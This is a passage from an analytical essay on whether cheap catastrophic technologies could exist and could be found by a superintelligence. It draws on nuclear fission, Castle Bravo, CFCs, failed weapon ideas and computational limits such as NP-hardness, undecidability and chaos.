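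The same point applies to the smallest estimate anyone has offered of the risk from colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. On the assumptions in the example above, the overall risk would still be about one in a million even if the calculated risk were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion.

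But the million depends on guesses, and the hardest to make is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A mistake in the cosmic-ray argument would not by itself be a reason to think that colliders make dangerous black holes. Independent arguments also help because, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, two arguments that fail for unrelated reasons are much less likely to fail together. The case for colliders combines theory with evidence from the Earth, the Moon and dense stars, although these share some assumptions about particle physics. The objection is a good reason to distrust tiny probability estimates, but it does little to make the original fears plausible.

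### What the bounds cannot reach

The collider argument works because cosmic rays already cause more energetic collisions than colliders do. It doesn't apply to conditions that don't occur in nature. For example, physicists can cool atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, which is colder than any known natural place, so we can't use cosmic rays to predict what happens at those temperatures. Cosmic rays also don't assemble molecules into complicated designs, so the argument doesn't cover those either.

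Bostrom points out that carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the Cambrian period than they are today, and complex life survived, so the climate cannot be extremely sensitive to that gas. He contrasts this with chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, which are also powerful greenhouse gases. They hardly occur in nature, so we could not have learned from Earth's history what would have happened if industry had needed them on a far larger scale.

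Physicists also cannot test a mechanism that nobody has thought of. They could test Teller's fear because he had described a particular reaction in a particular gas. The bounds are also strongest in extreme physics and weakest for new chemistry, biology and combinations of existing technologies, which are the most likely sources of a cheap, catastrophic technology if one exists.

### The silence of the sky

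If every civilisation discovers a catastrophic technology and dies, that would explain why astronomers have seen no sign of others. Sagan thought it premature to conclude that this happens, and the evidence for it is still weak.

The main alternative is that there are no other civilisations to see. Earlier writers often multiplied single best guesses for each step from a lifeless planet to a detectable civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, instead used the full range of scientific uncertainty about each step and found a 39 to 85 per cent chance that humans are alone in the observable universe.

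If that is right, a silent sky was at least 39 per cent likely even if civilisations never destroy themselves. Seeing a silent sky therefore multiplies the odds that they always destroy themselves by at most about 2.6, and by less if life is rarer. We also couldn't tell from the silence how they died, because expensive weapons or a slow environmental collapse would leave the sky just as quiet as a cheap technology would. A civilisation destroyed by its own intelligent machines might not leave a quiet sky, since the machines could spread through space.

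### The friendly world

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis with a "friendly world hypothesis". In its simplest form, it holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He deliberately did not make it the exact negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, so many possibilities lie between the two, such as a world with one dangerous technology that people would probably survive.

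For most of his life Nielsen assumed the world was friendly, as he thinks most people in science and technology do. When he asks people whether recipes for ruin are possible, some feel instinctively that they are, some feel that they aren't, and others don't want to discuss it. It worries him that quite a few imaginative scientists with a broad knowledge of technology find such recipes plausible. These scientists know how unlikely fire or superconductivity would have sounded before anyone had seen it. Their intuition deserves some weight, but they may be remembering the surprises that happened and forgetting the many imagined powers that turned out to be impossible, such as perpetual motion, which also had able supporters.

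In his November 2018 reply to Bostrom, Robin Hanson disputed the claim, made by people in the technology industry, that guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of these harms. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also cited Sandberg, who had plotted a standard index of how lethal weapons could be in theory. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do.

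This is a good reply to the view that the world is sliding steadily towards cheap mass destruction. If it were, there should be a growing number of medium-sized disasters, and people would have survived to record them. The reply is weaker against the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, because a single discovery could change what small groups can do without any earlier trend. The absence of past catastrophes is also partly a selection effect, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. Finally, past inventions are only what humans found by human methods. A superintelligence might look in different places, and would probably look in many more.

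Hanson also worries, more broadly, that very unlikely but extreme scenarios will distort policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. People can always imagine disasters that more government would prevent or cause. This is a reason for caution about Bostrom's remedies, which include much stronger policing and global governance, but it doesn't help us judge whether cheap, catastrophic technologies are possible.

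It is hard to be confident either way. The imagined cases show that a recipe for ruin would not have to violate any obvious principle, such as the conservation of energy. The Earth's long survival rules out many simple natural triggers. Neither point is enough to estimate the probability that a recipe for ruin exists among the many other technologies that could be designed, so any precise figure is mostly intuition.

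The answer may also change over time, because the danger of other technologies, like that of pandemics, depends on the conditions around them. Nielsen suggests that fire would be close to a recipe for ruin if the air held much more oxygen. Fire-resistant buildings, trained firefighters and laws about what people may burn make it a manageable hazard, although the chemistry is the same. Bostrom similarly describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closing when a defence becomes affordable. Some vulnerabilities may never close, and he thinks an adequate defence against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

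## How much had to be understood before past dangerous technologies were found?

A recipe for ruin might be possible but lie so far beyond present science that neither people nor machines will reach it for centuries. This is a natural hope given the size of the gap, but it assumes that people must understand most of nature before they can do great harm with it. We can check that assumption against a few historical cases.

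### Nuclear fission

When James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932, physicists had known for about twenty years that atoms have nuclei, and for even longer that atoms hold a great deal of energy. In 1903 Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. The novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy's work and put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914. But nobody knew how to release the energy on demand, so it was reasonable for Rutherford to call the idea of atomic power "moonshine" in 1933.

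Szilard's chain reaction needed an element whose nucleus gives off at least two neutrons when one hits it. He didn't know which element would do this, and he spent years on the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to say that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two.

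Physicists had been splitting uranium for four years without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons in 1934 and thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Fermi received the Nobel Prize in December 1938, partly for the supposed new elements.

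Even after the discovery, much of the relevant physics was unknown. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, "even the basic fission processes were very poorly known", according to Diven, Manley and Taschek in *Nuclear Data*. The physicists could not calculate the numbers they needed from theory, so they measured them. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* describes how they took apart four university accelerators, rebuilt them at Los Alamos and learned to make measurements on tiny samples. Emilio Segrè, one of the physicists, later wrote that the whole project would have failed if a few of these "unpredictable" numbers had differed by a factor of two. Richard Rhodes used the passage as an epigraph to *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986).

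Physicists also didn't know why nuclei hold together. They developed the modern theory of the strong force, which binds nuclei, only in the 1970s, almost thirty years after Hiroshima. Meitner and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of electrically charged liquid that can stretch and divide. Physicists still can't use the theory of the strong force to calculate in detail how a uranium nucleus splits, and reactor engineers rely on tables that combine measurements with approximate models.

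Nielsen draws a different lesson from the same history. He argues that the atomic bomb seems absurd until someone understands "a tremendous amount about the world", including relativity, particle physics and branching processes (in which each event triggers several more). He quotes Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy.

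This probably overstates how much people needed to know. Rutherford and Soddy made their estimate two years before Einstein published the relation between mass and energy. Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at Los Alamos, later pointed out that the theory of fission hardly needs relativity, because most of the energy comes from the electrical repulsion between the two halves of the nucleus. The essentials were fairly few, although some were hard to get.

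### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. According to Nielsen, the designers expected lithium-6 to add to the yield and lithium-7 to be inert, but the lithium-7 also reacted and nearly tripled the explosion. He calls this a case in which outstanding scientists failed to anticipate "a deadly possibility latent in nature".

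"Inert" probably overstates what physicists in general believed about lithium-7. On the day of the test, a journal happened to publish a paper that included an estimate for one of the lithium-7 reactions, though the figure was far too low (Bates and Chadwick, 2024, *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*). Los Alamos then re-examined the question and had a new value by July, based mostly on existing measurements. Better use of available data might therefore have corrected much of the error before the test.

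The surprise was also smaller than the usual story suggests. In *Castle Bravo*, an official American history of the test's fallout, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found a message that the designers had sent eleven days before the test. The scientists running the test had asked the designers for an upper limit on the yield, and the designers calculated one that they did not expect the bomb to reach but thought safety planners should allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet say that 15 megatons was within what the designers thought possible. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, a precaution that may have saved lives.

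Fallout still reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 people. It also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died months later of a disputed cause. People usually blame the miscalculated yield, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the expected yield, because the cloud would still have been huge. They point to a 7-megaton test in the same series whose cloud rose and spread almost as far. Their institutions, Los Alamos and a US defence agency, had an interest in how people see the test, but the message about the upper limit predates the test.

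The designers' best estimate of the yield was wrong, but they knew the yield was uncertain, so their safety margin was more useful than the estimate. Nobody can set such a margin for an effect they haven't thought of.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

In 1930 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, demonstrated a new refrigerant to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Refrigerators at the time used gases that were poisonous, flammable or both. Midgley's chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were neither, and they hardly reacted with anything. By the early 1970s, factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds.

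The same stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions don't use it up. The ozone layer protects life on the surface from much of the Sun's ultraviolet light.

James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gases. In 1974 he and Mario Molina reported that CFCs break down in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. They had worked this out largely from laboratory data and published reaction rates. They missed the worst effect, a sharp fall in ozone over Antarctica every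 spring, which British scientists reported in 1985. It happens because reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles make the chlorine there much more destructive.

Some of the relevant chemistry had been known since the 1930s. Sydney Chapman published a theory of how sunlight forms and destroys ozone in 1930, the year of Midgley's demonstration, and within a few years chemists had shown that chlorine exposed to light speeds up the breakdown of ozone. Scientists did not yet know how air moves between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and nobody could have known how much CFC industry would make. But a chemist who had asked where such a stable gas would end up could have suspected decades earlier that it might damage the ozone layer.

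The delay could have done much more harm. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry might have made the same products with bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

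| Case | What people knew | What they did not know | Sought or stumbled on? | Time before anyone recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Atoms have nuclei, and neutrons can enter them | Why nuclei hold together; what happens to uranium when neutrons hit it | Researchers stumbled on the reaction; governments then sought the bomb | Four years (1934 to 1938) |
| Castle Bravo | How to build a hydrogen bomb | How much lithium-7 would add | Designers stumbled on the extra yield while testing a weapon | Almost none, though the explanation took months |
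| CFCs | The gases were stable and safe to breathe in small amounts | Where they went after release and what they did there | Industry stumbled on it | About 44 years (1930 to 1974) |

### Sufficient understanding

In each of these cases, people knew enough about one particular system to produce an effect in it, but were far from a complete understanding of nature. We can call this sufficient local understanding. People can often measure the few numbers that matter without being able to explain them, as with Newton and the orbits of the planets.

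The gap between present knowledge and complete understanding therefore offers much less protection than its size suggests. Even if that gap is enormous, people could be close to knowing enough to build a dangerous technology. In 1932, physicists were only 13 years from building a nuclear bomb, although a theory of the strong force was still decades away.

People can also create a hazard with less knowledge than they would need to recognise it. Midgley could make CFCs without knowing anything about the stratosphere, and Fermi split uranium without realising it. Sometimes people recognise the hazard first. Biologists have warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, though nobody can make it yet. If a superintelligence designed thousands of useful new substances a year, some could be harmful in ways that nobody had asked it to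 consider. But it might also be much better than we are at working out where substances end up.

### Weapons that never arrived

All three cases are famous because something dangerous really happened, so they are a biased sample. To judge how often a suspected hazard turns out to be real, we would also have to count the ones that people sought or announced but never produced.

The hafnium bomb is one of the clearest failures. Some atomic nuclei can stay in an excited state, called an isomer, for a long time before releasing their extra energy. One hafnium isomer has a half-life of 31 years, and a gram of it stores about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. In 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made a sample release its energy slightly faster. If people could make the release fast enough,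 a very small bomb could be powerful.

Other physicists tried a much more intense X-ray beam at Argonne National Laboratory in 2001 and found no such effect. Theorists also knew of no process that would make X-rays work as well as Collins claimed. The journalist Sharon Weinberger describes in *Imaginary Weapons* (2006) how the US Defense Department's research agency funded the idea anyway. Even a real effect would not have been enough for a bomb, because nobody had shown that the energy released by one nucleus could trigger the next, as happens in fission. The material would also have been extremely expensive to make.

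The physics of antimatter weapons is sound, but nobody can get enough antimatter to build one. When a particle of antimatter meets its ordinary counterpart, their whole mass turns into energy. One gram of antimatter meeting a gram of ordinary matter would release about as much energy as 43,000 tonnes of TNT. Carl Anderson discovered the first antimatter particle, the positron, in 1932, the same year the neutron was discovered. The US Air Force was still looking into possible antimatter weapons in the early 2000s.

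CERN has estimated that annihilating antimatter releases only about a ten-billionth of the energy its scientists use to make it. At that rate, making one gram would take as much energy as the world now consumes in about 3,000 years. Antimatter also annihilates on contact with an ordinary container, so experimenters have to hold it in a vacuum with electric and magnetic fields.

Both failed because no usable stock of the hafnium isomer or of antimatter exists in nature, so anyone who wants a weapon has to put the energy in first, very inefficiently. Uranium already contains the energy that fission releases, because it formed in violent events in space before the Earth existed. This suggests that a cheap catastrophic technology would have to draw on something already abundant, such as stored energy or the ability of living things to multiply. This requirement rules out some of the more exotic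 proposals, but not the whole category.

Sometimes a calculation was enough to dismiss an idea. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards. When an official asked Robert Watson-Watt about such rays in 1935, he and his assistant Arnold Wilkins worked out that the rays would need impossible amounts of power. They suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead, which led to British radar.

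Other ideas remain untested, so they can't be counted as failures. In 1950 Szilard described a hydrogen bomb that would spread radioactive cobalt, and he thought a small number could make the whole world uninhabitable. Nielsen doubts they would be that destructive, and as far as he knows nobody has built one.

Nobody has a full list of ideas for dangerous technologies, so we can't calculate how often they succeed. The ones that worked still refute the claim that people must understand nearly everything before they can do great harm, because one clear counterexample is enough. To show that a superintelligence would probably find something catastrophic, we would also need to know how many hazards there are and how hard they are to reach.

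### Could a superintelligence in 1800 have thought of nuclear weapons?

Nielsen wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 "couldn't have thought its way to nukes". He thought it would have needed many experiments and much better models of the world before nuclear weapons even seemed plausible. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied that the Sun was enough evidence to give large explosions a meaningful probability. Nobody could explain what powered it, and Newton had resorted to imagining angels pushing comets into it as fuel. Nielsen himself cites Branwen's reply as an example of how much a clever person can sometimes deduce from very little evidence.

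Rough calculations support Branwen's point fairly well. By 1800 astronomers had a good estimate of the distance to the Sun, and Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurement of the Earth's density let them work out the Sun's mass. Anyone with a thermometer and some water could have measured the strength of sunlight, although nobody did it well until the 1830s. Together these figures show that a Sun made of coal would burn out in about 5,000 years, even with unlimited oxygen, and some naturalists already thought the Earth was much older than that.

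But the Sun's energy had another possible explanation besides coal and an unknown source. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Kelvin argued that the Sun could shine for tens of millions of years by slowly shrinking under its own gravity. A superintelligence in 1800 could have thought of this too, and would have had no evidence against it. Geologists gradually found signs that the Earth was older than that, and in 1899 Thomas Chamberlin used them to argue that atoms might contain enormous energies. This was very close to the deduction that Branwen had in mind, but it depended on a century of new evidence about rocks.

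The Sun is also a poor hint that an explosion is possible. It gives off only about a five-thousandth of a watt per kilogram, several thousand times less than a human body, and is bright because it is so large. Exploding stars would have been a better hint. Tycho Brahe saw one in 1572 and Johannes Kepler saw another in 1604, and astronomers now think that both were thermonuclear explosions. A superintelligence could have worked out that the stars were very far away, and therefore that these events released immense energy, but it could not have worked out what caused them.

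Some people argue that a superintelligence could have deduced quantum mechanics from things anyone could see in 1800, such as the colours of hot metal and of salts in a flame. This is hard to rule out, but those observations would fit many possible theories, and physicists needed precise measurements to choose between them.

To get from any of these hints to a bomb, the superintelligence would have had to know that atoms have nuclei, that neutrons exist and that neutrons split uranium. Chemists had known about uranium since Martin Klaproth identified it in 1789, but nothing they had noticed set it apart as a source of energy. Theory alone could not have revealed the mixture of isotopes in the ground, because that mixture is a result of the Earth's history. The superintelligence would also have needed the numbers that Segrè called unpredictable, and then an industrial project, which cost humans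 more than $20 billion in today's money. Humans had a far stronger hint in 1903, when Rutherford and Soddy published their estimate, and still took 42 years to build a bomb.

Branwen is therefore right that a superintelligence could have taken the possibility seriously, and Nielsen is right that it could not have produced a design by thought alone. With even a modest laboratory, it might have done much better than people did. Abraham Bennet described the gold-leaf electroscope, a simple detector of electric charge, in 1787. Physicists later used electroscopes to study radioactivity, because radiation makes air conduct electricity, which drains the instrument's charge. Someone in 1800 who had a reason to hold uranium ore near an electroscope could probably have discovered radioactivity almost a century before Becquerel.

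## What could be worked out by reasoning from the laws already known?

A superintelligence built today would have far more to reason from than one built in 1800. It would know the Core Theory, which covers nearly everything that happens in an ordinary laboratory, and have two more centuries of published measurements. Nielsen considers it a fundamental question when such a system could deduce emergent laws from the accurate theories underneath them, though he doesn't claim to know the answer. He expects that existing theories contain many emergent phenomena nobody has noticed, and that a superintelligence would eventually find many of them and gain kinds of power that humans lack.

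### Secret codes and running water

Nielsen's example of success is public-key cryptography. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the version that became standard. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

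Discovering public-key encryption required no experiment, and the mathematics behind it dates mostly from the eighteenth century. People had not thought to look for such a system. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised by 1970 that it might be possible but couldn't find the right mathematics. His colleague Clifford Cocks heard about the problem in 1973 and reportedly solved it in an evening.

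Nielsen uses the flow of water as an example of a deduction that people have not managed. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes worked out the equations for ordinary fluids in the first half of the nineteenth century. The same equations describe water, honey and air, with different values for a few constants such as viscosity. Schrödinger's equation, published in 1926, governs the electrons and nuclei in water, so the flow should follow from it. Nielsen says that, as far as he knows, physicists still can't deduce even the Navier–Stokes equations this way, although they have studied water from first principles for decades.

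This failure matters less than it may seem. A theorist could reach the form of the equations without quantum mechanics, because it comes mostly from the conservation of mass and momentum, plus a simple assumption about friction between layers of fluid. Physicists have also simulated water using approximate quantum calculations and obtained roughly the right viscosity. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced a mathematical derivation of fluid equations from collisions between hard spheres. But the spheres in their derivation behave like a thin gas, and all these researchers already knew which equations they were looking for.

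The physicist Victor Weisskopf imagined brilliant theorists who had lived indoors all their lives and never seen nature. He guessed that they would predict atoms, molecules, crystals and gases, but probably not liquids. Theorists do sometimes predict a state of matter before anyone has observed it, however. In 1925 Albert Einstein extended work by Satyendra Nath Bose and concluded that atoms in a cold enough gas would gather in a single quantum state. Experimenters first made such a gas 70 years later.

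### The cost of exact answers

The most direct way to work out the consequences of known laws is to simulate everything. For quantum systems, the computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles. Quantum mechanics describes a particle that has two possible states, such as spin up and spin down, with two numbers, one for each state. Two such particles have four joint states, each with its own number. Every further particle doubles the count, so describing *n* particles takes 2ⁿ numbers.

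An exact description of the quantum state of 50 particles, each with two possible states, takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would roughly fill the memory of the largest supercomputers. For 300 particles, it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, or about twenty billion for every atom in the observable universe. A drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules.

Faster thinking would hardly help. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that machines on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than people. But each extra particle doubles the work of an exact simulation, so a speed-up of 10,000 would allow only 13 more particles, and a speed-up of a billion about 30.

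Exact simulation is rarely the only method, so computer scientists also ask how hard a problem is for the best possible method. They count a problem as easy, and place it in the class P, if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if nobody knows how to find them quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would solve all of NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

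This is why Nielsen uses NP-hard problems to illustrate the intellectual barrier. He points out that many problems of technical design, and the search for mathematical proofs, also have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to find some designs, even though it would recognise them at once if it saw them.

However, NP-hardness means only that some cases of a problem are hard to solve exactly. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 stops. For a map of nearly two million places, they have found a route provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. A designer seldom needs the best possible answer. Some problems do seem to be hard even in ordinary cases, though, and public-key cryptography depends on this.

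### How hard is chemistry?

The formal result most relevant to new materials and molecules concerns the lowest-energy arrangement of a molecule's electrons, which largely determines its shape and reactions. Chemists usually calculate this arrangement with density functional theory. The full description of the electrons grows exponentially with their number, so the theory uses their density at each point in space instead. The method would be exact if anyone knew a formula called the universal functional, which is the same for every system of electrons. Chemists have developed hundreds of approximations to use in its place.

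*Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proved that there is almost certainly no quick way to compute this formula accurately in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, which contains problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly but probably couldn't find quickly. The proof takes a grid of quantum spins already known to encode such problems and converts it into electrons that hop around a grid. A separately adjustable magnetic field at each site specifies the problem, so the difficulty comes from a pattern of fields chosen to make the problem hard.

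Schuch and Verstraete say that density functional theory remains highly successful in practice because much lower accuracy usually suffices. They also proved that the Hartree–Fock method, an older approximation that chemists use every day, is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). In *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013), Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete found that a common approximate form of the theory is also NP-complete in the worst case. Since chemists get useful results from both methods, the worst cases can't be typical of their work.

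Chan (2024) explains in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* that distant parts of a molecule usually have little effect on each other, so most of the exponentially many numbers carry no useful information. Chemists start with a simple approximate description and then refine it. Chan conjectures that the computation this refinement needs grows only as a power of the system's size and the accuracy required, although his evidence comes from a few small molecules and simplified models. Finding the right starting description could still take exponentially long in materials such as spin glasses, where magnetic interactions between atoms favor conflicting alignments, but most chemical systems are not like this.

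A recent calculation supports him. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme whose core is a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms. Researchers had often cited this cluster as a problem that might need a quantum computer. The standard simplified model has 152 two-state units, so a complete description could take up to 6 × 10⁴⁵ numbers. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the task as ranking many fairly simple candidates. It estimates the lowest energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry, whereas one earlier attempt was off by around 63.

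Their estimate relies on extrapolation, because the best strict upper limit they calculated was almost 9 kilocalories per mole higher. It also describes the cluster at rest and doesn't explain how the enzyme works. Chan co-wrote the paper, so the result is not independent support for his view. Still, a better idea let ordinary computers handle a problem that many people had thought was beyond them, and one would expect a superintelligence to make this kind of advance.

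Chan also describes predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein, an ordinary problem that remains hard. Chemists have to calculate a small difference between two large effects. Because the atoms keep moving, a proper simulation takes about 100 million energy calculations. To finish in a day, a computer would have about a millisecond for each. Standard quantum methods take longer than that, so chemists use faster approximate models, which they fit to quantum calculations.

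Nielsen suggests that a superintelligence might build a quantum successor that could tackle a different class of problems. A quantum computer could hold the state of 300 two-state particles in 300 qubits. However, for the most common task in quantum chemistry, *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) concludes that nobody has yet found evidence of an exponential advantage over classical computers across chemistry. A smaller advantage could still be useful.

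### Questions that no method can settle

Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no general method can solve them, however much time is available. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this for the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will stop or run for ever.

Physics contains undecidable problems too. The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, and it strongly affects how the material behaves when cold. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no method can tell in every case whether a material has one. The proof uses a grid of particles that interact only with their neighbours, designed so that the grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of a program running. The grid has a gap if and only if the program stops, so a general method for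 finding gaps would solve the halting problem. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result from grids to chains.

The theorem is strictly about infinitely large systems, but it has consequences for finite ones. Some of these grids appear to have no gap at every size tested, until a gap suddenly appears at some larger size. No general method can calculate that size in advance, so tests on small samples can't always predict how large ones behave. However, Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the researchers did not know whether the effect would survive small changes to the interactions.

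Undecidability also bears on the physicist Philip Anderson's argument, in his 1972 essay "More Is Different", that being able to reduce everything to simple laws doesn't mean being able to rebuild the universe from them. He wrote that at each new level of complexity "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary" (quoted in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, 2022). The essay became a founding text on emergence, although it doesn't use the word, according to the memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025).

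In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook, Nielsen et al. (2008) tried to prove Anderson's claim mathematically. They studied the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. They designed repeating patterns of interactions whose lowest-energy state records the steps of a computation, then added blocks that magnify the result so that the grid's overall magnetisation depends on what the computation does. Even someone who knew every interaction would therefore have no general way to work out the overall magnetisation.

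This theorem also requires an infinite grid, and the authors accept that most scientists consider any finite system computable. They reply that physicists can't understand real materials without concepts such as phase transitions, which are exact only for infinite systems. This is a good defence of Anderson's view of scientific understanding, but it gives little reason to think a superintelligence couldn't make a dangerous discovery, because building a device only requires predicting what one finite object will do. A long enough calculation would always give that prediction, although it might take too long to be practical.

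*The problem of what exists* distinguishes weak from strong emergence, which people often confuse. A weakly emergent property follows in principle from the microscopic laws, however difficult the mathematics. Even a being that knew every particle's position and had unlimited ability to calculate could not derive a strongly emergent one. If strong emergence occurs in nature, some phenomena could not be discovered by reasoning from those laws. No experiment so far has clearly shown it, so it would be unwise to rely on it as protection against a superintelligence.

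### Growing errors

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the starting measurement is wrong by *d*, then after time *t* the forecast is wrong by roughly *d* × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow about tenfold every 10 million years. After 100 million years, it would be about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

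A superintelligence couldn't reason its way past this limit, because the information it would need is missing from the measurement. Undecidability can be an even more serious limit. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) explains that the long-term behaviour of some simple systems is unpredictable even if the starting conditions are known exactly. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving through a suitably shaped landscape can act as a computer, so its long-term behaviour can depend on whether a program halts.

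Averages are often much easier to predict than individual events. Nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. The molecules in a tyre collide chaotically, but the pressure stays steady. Most technology depends on such averages.

### Designers can choose their problems

Engineers can also avoid designs whose behavior they can't predict. In the 1970s Lockheed engineers wanted an aircraft that would hardly show up on radar. They used the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's 1962 equations for how waves scatter from edges. Their computer program could handle only flat surfaces, so they built the aircraft out of flat panels. The theory only had to work for the shape they chose, and tests on models confirmed that it did.

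In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape unlike any known in nature. They made it and found that its measured structure closely matched the design. Nobody could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins at the time, but the team could choose a simple and very stable design.

This freedom greatly reduces the protection the formal limits provide, because someone looking for a dangerous technology needs only one that works and can ignore every design that is too hard to analyse. Proving that no such technology exists requires considering every design, including the hard ones. The hardness results may therefore be a greater obstacle to guaranteeing safety than to discovering something dangerous.

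However, designers can't choose the world their inventions operate in for its predictability. An aircraft flies through air that engineers have measured thoroughly, but something that spread by itself would encounter living things, weather and people trying to stop it.

### What AlphaFold solved

Predicting the shapes of proteins is a good test of how much the formal limits matter. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a very simplified model, where the chain lies on a grid and has only two kinds of unit. Yet many real proteins fold in a fraction of a second, even though cells can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. Natural proteins are mostly easy cases, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

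In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system made by DeepMind, won a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its predictions of a typical protein's main chain were off by about the width of an atom, and the next best entry's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

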